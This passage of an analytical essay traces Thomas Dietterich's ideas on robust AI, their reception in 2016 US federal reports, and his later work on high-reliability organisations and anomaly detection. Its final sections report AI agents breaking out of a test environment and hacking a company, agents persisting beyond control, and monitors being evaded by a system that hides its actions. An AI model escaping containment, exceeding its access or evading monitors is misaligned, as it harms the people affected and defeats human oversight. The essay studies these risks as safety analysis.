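Neither method covers an outcome that nobody has listed. The council's suggestion for the caption program goes a little further because it includes having people look through the results, and a person can recognise an unacceptable caption without having predicted it.

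The policy report's description of such tests as a way to "rule out" bad outcomes is too optimistic. Dietterich was more accurate when he said in Pittsburgh that a search for flaws cannot verify safety.

### People and machines as a team

The council said that in many applications, a human-machine team can do better than either alone because each makes up for the other's weaknesses. In an example from breast cancer diagnosis, an AI system had an error rate of 7.5% on images of lymph node tissue, and a pathologist had an error rate of 3.5%. Combining the two lowered the rate to 0.5%, about 85% below the pathologist's. The R&D plan uses the same figures.

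Wang and colleagues, who built the AI system, measured its performance in *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2016) by a score called the area under the curve. The "error rate" is the amount by which that score falls short of 100%, not the share of patients who would get a wrong diagnosis. Given one slide with cancer and one without, the system rated the healthy slide as more suspicious 7.5% of the time.

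The pathologist and the system assessed the slides separately, and the researchers combined the results. The experiment therefore shows that the two made different mistakes, which is necessary for redundancy to help. It did not test whether a pathologist who saw the system's answer would know when to believe it.

Later evidence on that point is discouraging. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Teams of humans and AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever partner was better alone. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. They also did worse on tasks that involved making a decision than on those that involved creating something.

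The cancer slides were a favourable case by this standard, because the pathologist was better than the system. Such cases should become rarer as AI improves. The experiments predate the models of 2026, so the size of the effect may have changed, but people would not learn when to overrule AI just because it had improved.

The task force had seen part of this problem. Strategy 2, on collaboration between people and AI, warns against designs that lead people to trust a system too much or too little. It says that training should teach operators what a system can and cannot do and how it is likely to fail, and that the system should tell its operator about important changes but interrupt only when necessary. It also recommends further research on methods including active learning, in which a program asks an expert about the cases it is unsure of. In his May slides, Dietterich called for much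 the same understanding between person and machine, with more attention to how to measure it.

### How much came from Dietterich

The reports' own attributions give a first indication of his influence:

| Passage in the federal reports | What Dietterich or AAAI had said | Source the reports give |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from closed to open worlds | Systems must cope with unknown unknowns | None |
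| A mature field of AI safety engineering | AAAI asked for such a discipline | "A common theme" of the Pittsburgh workshop |
| Four sources of risk | Three are among the five risks in his 2015 article with Horvitz | A Defense Department presentation from 2015 |
| A test for every bad outcome | Adversarial testing | Moore |
| Principles for human-machine teams | People need to know what a system can and cannot do | A textbook chapter on engineering psychology |
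| More investment in AI safety | His 2015 article with Horvitz called for more research | That article and three other works |

The last row is the strongest evidence. A footnote in Strategy 4 of the R&D plan cites *Rise of Concerns About AI* alongside *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and two other surveys of the subject. This shows that the task force knew of Dietterich's work, but the article is one of four examples and the footnote does not mention his talk.

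AAAI's written comment is a second possible route. Its Government Relations Committee prepared the comment "in coordination with the President of AAAI". The comment does not name the president, who was probably Dietterich. Spice gave him that title in June, although his term ended that year.

The text in the OSTP collection reads like his work. It raises the questions of how to make AI robust to "unknown unknowns" and what kinds of explanation would help people work reliably with AI. It also includes proposals for systems to examine their own abilities and limits, and for AI programs to monitor other AI systems for anomalous behaviour and shut them down safely.

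AAAI's request for a discipline of AI safety engineering is the one that most closely matches the policy report, specifically Recommendation 19. Both AAAI and the report held that the field should learn from other kinds of engineering. But AAAI also wanted the government to fund the research, which Recommendation 19 does not mention. It also wanted the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions so that people could oversee them, but none of the report's 23 recommendations proposes such a limit.

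Even the match on safety engineering has other explanations. Carnegie Mellon University had announced before the workshop that it wanted AI and assurance specialists to work together. The R&D plan also cites a 2013 paper by Roman Yampolskiy with "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" in its title.

The other ideas were also circulating widely. Horvitz had given his own AAAI presidential address in 2008 on AI in the open world. MIRI researcher Andrew Critch wrote, in a comment that MIRI excerpted, that to know a system is secure, "you need to search creatively for ways in which it might fail". The Pittsburgh attendee recorded Dietterich saying something very similar, and there is no sign that either man took it from the other.

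People who worked on the federal reports also spoke at the workshop. According to Carnegie Mellon University's programme, Felten opened the public workshop, and two members of the R&D plan's task force, Matheny and John Launchbury of DARPA, spoke in the session before Dietterich's. They may have heard his talk, but there is no record of what they took from it.

The policy report does not include Dietterich in its references, although it cites two talks from the Washington workshop, where he also spoke, and a paper by Anupam Datta, who spoke in the session after Dietterich's in Pittsburgh. The two Pittsburgh speakers it singles out, Moore and Amodei, are both listed in the university's programme for the preparatory Monday. Dietterich was one of several people making similar arguments to officials, and no passage in either report can be traced to his talk.

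### The forecast about general AI

The council came closest to the mood at the Pittsburgh workshop when it discussed general AI, its term for a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It concluded that fears of superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy".

One reason was that the council shared what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It noted that forecasters had a long history of optimism. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. The council also doubted that an intelligence explosion was likely, or even possible.

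Its other reason was that the best policies for the near to medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. In either case, governments should work on existing security, privacy and safety problems and invest in research on longer-term ones. This argument depends on the long timescale, because a government that expected general AI in three years might want to restrict who could build it, and work on safer cars would be poor preparation for that.

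The council's evidence on timing was more mixed than its conclusion. It cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. But in the covering letter, the president's science adviser and the chief technology officer called it "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by October 2036, which is hard to reconcile with even odds by 2040.

The council recommended watching for signs that it was wrong. Researchers had suggested several milestones, including transfer learning, where a program applies what it has learned to new tasks. The policy report gives the example of a model trained to translate English into Spanish that then learns much faster to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. By the early 2020s, a single language model could do all three tasks.

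The R&D plan also put general AI decades away, but its research agenda gave the risk more weight. It called for research on how to monitor whether systems that rewrite their own software keep their original goals, confine these systems during evaluation, teach them what their users value, and stop them from altering those values.

MIRI called the policy report "very promising". It welcomed the report's acknowledgement of the debate and its call to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. It also noted that the council had discussed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and cited a MIRI paper on past AI predictions. This was a generous reading, since the report said that superintelligence, MIRI's main concern, should not be the main driver of policy. Other commenters had urged OSTP to give that risk even less weight. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, thought doomsday scenarios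 belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

Forecasts from November 2026 make the council's timescale look much too long. "Q3.5 Timelines Update", from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

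Erdil's median is compatible with "decades" and happens to match the year in the survey the council cited. The 20% chance is not compatible with "very unlikely" by 2036, especially because surpassing every expert is harder than meeting the council's definition of general AI. The covering letter's prediction could still come true, since its 20-year period ends in 2036, but it was far too confident.

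## What became of the argument after 2016

Dietterich kept arguing for robust AI, but he came to think that the organisation running the algorithms mattered as much as improving them. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) called the eight suggestions in Dietterich's presidential address "well worth reading" and said he had discovered them only after his own book on the subject came out.

### High-reliability organisations

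After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Charles Perrow argued that catastrophes are unavoidable in any sufficiently complex system. Partly in reply, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology with very few accidents. These included air traffic control teams, nuclear plants and aircraft carriers. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) argued that when AI is put to high-risk uses, the people and the AI together must function as a high-reliability organisation.

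He came to the idea through weapons, as he explained in AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019). Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* describes how the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis automated defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard. The US Navy then overhauled its training of Aegis crews and adopted many practices of high-reliability organisations. Researchers had identified five:

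- Staff assume that the system can fail in ways nobody has seen yet. They study near misses, and treat a lack of them as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- The organisation hires people with different backgrounds, so that they will come up with rival explanations of the same event.
- A small group always keeps the whole operation in view.
- Teams practise improvising.
- Anyone can halt operations, and in a crisis the person with the right expertise decides, whatever their rank.

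The first practice is an organisation's answer to unknown unknowns. It doesn't require anyone to guess what the next failure will be.

Dietterich wanted AI systems to copy these practices. A system should watch for anomalies in its own behaviour, its human team and its surroundings. It should also combine several different models, and track its own expertise and its colleagues' well enough to pass a problem to the right person.

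He also argued that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot achieve high reliability. South Wales Police had used face recognition at 15 public events. It led them to 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms, so there were about 180 alarms per event and 91% were false. A team with careful procedures could check that many, but an officer with a body camera, facing someone believed to be armed, could not check even one.

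His most debatable proposal was that AI should monitor the team for faults such as complacency and overconfidence, and have the power to halt operations. This works only where stopping is safe. A ship under missile attack may have no safe way to stop defending itself, and a system that misjudged its crew could cause the accident it was meant to prevent.

In a set of undated slides, Dietterich, in *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, graded the state of the art:

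| Task | AI alone | AI with a human team |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the situation | A | C |
| Detecting anomalies and near misses | B | C |
| Explaining them | D | D |
| Improvising a solution | F | D |

Adding people improved only the last grade. Dietterich blamed poor interfaces and communication for the C in the first row. The crew of the USS John McCain, for example, thought one slider controlled both engines when it controlled only one, and the ship turned into the path of another ship. The low grades for explaining and improvising probably need revising, since language models can now suggest causes and workarounds, though their suggestions may be wrong.

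### How a system measures surprise

The slides also set out how a system can detect anomalies while it is running:

1. The system keeps a probability for each state the world might be in.
2. It revises those probabilities after each observation.
3. It chooses an action and predicts what state will follow.
4. From that prediction, it works out how probable each possible next observation is.
5. When the observation arrives, the system computes the anomaly score, −log P(observation), and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

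The less probable the observation, the higher the score. Suppose a model allows a pump to be either healthy, with a probability of 90%, or leaking, with a probability of 10%. With natural logarithms and a threshold of 5, the scores are:

| Pressure reading | Probability if healthy | Probability if leaking | Overall probability | Score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 30% | 88.5% | 0.12 | No |
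| Low | 4.9% | 69.9% | 11.4% | 2.17 | No |
| Very high | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 6.91 | Yes |

A leak is a known unknown. A low reading raises its probability from 10% to 61%, and the system can plan accordingly. A very high reading is equally unlikely with or without a leak, so the probability of a leak stays at 10%, and without the anomaly score the system would carry on as before.

Even if the model is right, a pump that reports every minute will give 1.4 very high readings a day by chance. An operator who raises the threshold above 6.91 to stop these false alarms will also miss any real fault that produces the same reading.

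An alarm doesn't identify the cause, either. Dietterich met this problem in a network of African weather stations, where a strange combination of temperature and humidity could mean that either sensor had broken. His group addressed it by scoring several views of the data, such as each sensor's recent history and the readings at neighbouring stations. If the temperature history looks normal, the humidity sensor is more likely to be the broken one. This working method is similar to the redundancy he described in Pittsburgh, but more modest.

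His group also compared eight anomaly detectors on a large set of benchmarks. Isolation forest, which splits the data at random and gives high anomaly scores to points that a few splits separate from the rest, did best. The two methods that draw a boundary around the normal data did worst, and the other five were about equal.

### Detecting new categories

A biologist using the stream-insect classifier would want to know how many unfamiliar creatures it will miss at a given threshold. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018), by Liu, Garrepalli, Dietterich and colleagues, addresses this by comparing a clean sample, containing only known kinds, with an unlabelled sample from the field.

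Suppose 10% of the field sample belongs to new kinds, and a threshold flags 5% of the clean sample and 13.5% of the field sample. Known insects make up the other 90% of the field sample, and flagging 5% of them accounts for 4.5 of the 13.5 percentage points. The remaining 9 points must come from the new kinds, which make up 10 points of the sample, so the threshold catches 90% of them. The team proved that with enough data, the method will very probably achieve whatever detection rate the user chooses.

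The user must supply an upper limit on the share of new kinds, and setting it too high causes extra false alarms. The guarantee also covers only the sort of novelty present in the field sample, and not a species that first arrives next year, so it only partly solves the problem of unknown unknowns.

The method also needs a good anomaly score, and neural networks made that harder to get. In *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) described a test in which a network was trained on 80 kinds of image and then shown 20 new ones. Each method was measured by the chance that a random new image would get a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5. Isolation forest, which had won the earlier benchmark, scored 0.51 when it used the network's internal features. The best method scored 0.72. It took the network's highest raw score for any known class and treated a low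 value as a sign of novelty.

Dietterich and Alex Guyer explained the result with what they called the familiarity hypothesis. A network learns features that tell the known classes apart, and a new object activates few of them. The network therefore detects an elephant as new by the absence of familiar features, not by the presence of a trunk. To test this, they blurred the object in each picture and measured which features changed. As the hypothesis predicted, most of the score came from features that the object had activated.

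A detector of this kind makes predictable mistakes. It would accept an elephant with wings as an elephant, because it ignores the wings, and it might flag an ordinary elephant standing half behind a tree. Across the tests Dietterich cited, the method scored between 0.73 and 0.91. Even a score of 0.91 means that when a new image is paired with a known one, the new image looks more familiar 9% of the time.

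Dietterich saw more promise in foundation models, which learn from very broad collections of data and so have features for most of what people already know. By April 2025, he was calling anomaly detection methods "mature", though he still warned that none is guaranteed to detect everything new (Dietterich, 2025, *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*).

### Safety as continuous control

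In 2016 Dietterich had mostly discussed how to build a robust system. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) treated safety as something people have to keep restoring. He took the idea from the engineer Nancy Leveson, who describes safety as a control problem. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm by detecting and correcting changes in temperature. For an AI system, the "controller" is the organisations that build and run it, along with regulators and elected officials. They have to correct for disturbances such as budget cuts, staff reductions and new conditions in the outside world. Dietterich said that only humans currently did this work, and asked whether AI could help.

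Dietterich proposed counting anomalies and near misses as early warnings. But a count can fall because a company detects fewer near misses, even if just as many occur. If a company detects half of 40 near misses, it records 20. If it then cuts its monitoring staff and detects only a quarter of another 40, it records 10 and appears safer. A manager whose bonus depends on a low count has a reason to make that cut.

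Some near misses are also hard to recognise. Dietterich gave the example of a car that must stay two metres from pedestrians. If a pedestrian sees it coming and jumps clear, the car records that it kept its distance. To detect the near miss, the car would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still, which requires a causal model. Judea Pearl's theory of causality provides the mathematics, but in April 2025 Dietterich described the problem as "unstudied" and offered it to students as a thesis topic.

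He reported more progress in searching for flaws. AdvSim, a program by Wang and colleagues, alters the movements of other vehicles in a simulation to make a self-driving system fail. It increased collisions by 376%, and retraining the system on the cases it found brought collisions back down, to 17.7% of cases. Dietterich noted that this was still much higher than the rate expected in normal driving, because the cases were chosen to be dangerous.

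Importance sampling can correct for that choice. If a search samples foggy landings 100 times as often as they really occur, each failure it finds in fog counts as a hundredth of a failure. In a runway-detection example, 57.2% of the cases picked by a directed search were failures, compared with 0.6% of random cases. The corrected estimate of the failure rate was 0.58%. A search can therefore help measure risk, but the correction depends on a model of how often each situation arises, so a situation missing from the model contributes nothing to the estimate.

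That is one reason Dietterich thinks design is never finished. Engineers who optimise for cost or weight produce designs that withstand known hazards but are fragile to others. He wants them to keep their design tools and records ready so they can go back and choose a different design when a new hazard appears. AI could make some repairs itself, such as adding a hazard to a route planner, but others would need a complete redesign.

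This approach is easier to apply to a lorry on a motorway than to a general-purpose chatbot. Safety engineers begin by defining the conditions in which a system will operate. Dietterich acknowledged that general-purpose AI has no such definition outside narrow applications, that its possible harms are very wide-ranging, and that the technology keeps changing. He also said the "controller" was poorly developed in both companies and governments.

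### Federal policy after 2016

The National Science and Technology Council revised its R&D plan in 2019 and 2023. Both editions kept the strategies on human-AI collaboration and on safety and security. The 2019 edition added a strategy on partnerships with the private sector, and the 2023 edition added one on international cooperation. It also listed existential risk from general AI among the long-term dangers, a marked change in tone from the 2016 policy report.

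President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI in January 2025. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published that July, prioritized faster development and lighter regulation but still recommended research on interpretability, control and robustness. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...", November 2026), but no written record of the talks included the agreement.

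Robustness has therefore remained a federal research goal. But Dietterich later demanded that an organisation be reliable before it deploys AI. That demand concerns how operators behave, which a research plan cannot enforce.

### The argument and the systems of 2026

Recent tests support his concern with reliability. In "Humanity's First Exam" (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. The best five answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Repeating questions would not lower the score of a model that always failed the same ones, so the drop means the models sometimes fail on questions they can answer. This makes it hard for a user to learn when to trust them.

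Dietterich's broader criticism of language models has held up less well. In a March 2026 podcast, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Machine Learning*, he said the field was in a crisis because its models interpolate between training examples and do not learn rules that extend beyond them. He said they could recite the rules of chess and then make illegal moves. In Oberlin College's *Running to the Noise, Episode 23*, he added that models trained to multiply eight-digit numbers could not multiply sixteen-digit ones. But in October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain problems are (Lance Fortnow, "The Exponential Time Refutation", October 2026). That result is hard to explain if AI systems can only interpolate.

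Dietterich made a stronger point on the podcast when he said that language models have trouble judging whether they had any training data relevant to a question. This is the old problem of the twig and the insect, now in a system that can generate text about almost anything.

His view of losing control of AI has changed more. In summer 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huo (2026) reported in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* that researchers feared safety was falling behind in the race for more powerful systems. Etzioni (2026) described in *Etzioni on AI* a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark. They disagreed over whether the breakout was rogue AI or human error, but agreed that companies could not regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

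Dietterich saw both a rogue system and a human failure. In a discussion that AIhub (2026) published that November, he compared such agents to old computer viruses that still survive on the internet. He said AI systems could build programs that persist in the same way, and that in that sense "we will lose control of those things". In 2015 he and Horvitz had written of a risk that many might judge very small and remote. He now expects a loss of control of this kind, though his claim is narrower than a prediction of superintelligence, because a program need not be very clever to be hard to remove.

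He pointed out that people can still cut off an agent that relies on a company's language model. They would need to tell agents apart to do this, so he wanted each one to have a cryptographic identity. This would not stop an agent running a freely downloadable model on its own hardware.

He also said that OpenAI had monitored its agents poorly and was not properly organised for the task. Another participant, Rina Dechter, asked why there had been thousands of hacking incidents and why nobody had stopped after the first. A high-reliability organisation would have halted after the first incident. Dietterich concluded that fully autonomous agents were a "pipe dream", since someone must always pay for monitoring. He may be underestimating how cheap monitoring could become if AI does more of it, which he recommended in 2018.

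The best case for Dietterich's emphasis on robustness is that many robustness measures work whatever causes a failure. OpenAI restricted its agents' access, monitored them and stopped them without first having to determine whether they were confused or disobedient. These measures also help with the everyday errors that Kelly and colleagues found, which affect far more people than a breakout does.

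The strongest objection to Dietterich's argument is that most of his technical methods treat failures as accidents. A monitor that misses 2% of dangerous inputs gives good protection if those inputs arrive at random, but little against a system that can work out which ones it misses. A harmful action that looks routine will also get a low anomaly score. The UK AI Security Institute's account of a test incident, "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (October 2026), suggests that missing knowledge may not explain all harmful conduct, since the model involved often identified such conduct as harmful when asked about it separately.

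Dietterich's definition of robustness covers mistakes in the goals people set, and his organisational remedies could catch some deliberate misconduct. But his five practices, drawn from air traffic control and nuclear plants, were not designed for machinery that can hide things from its operators. Staff trained to look for malfunctions would also have to consider that the system might be doing this.
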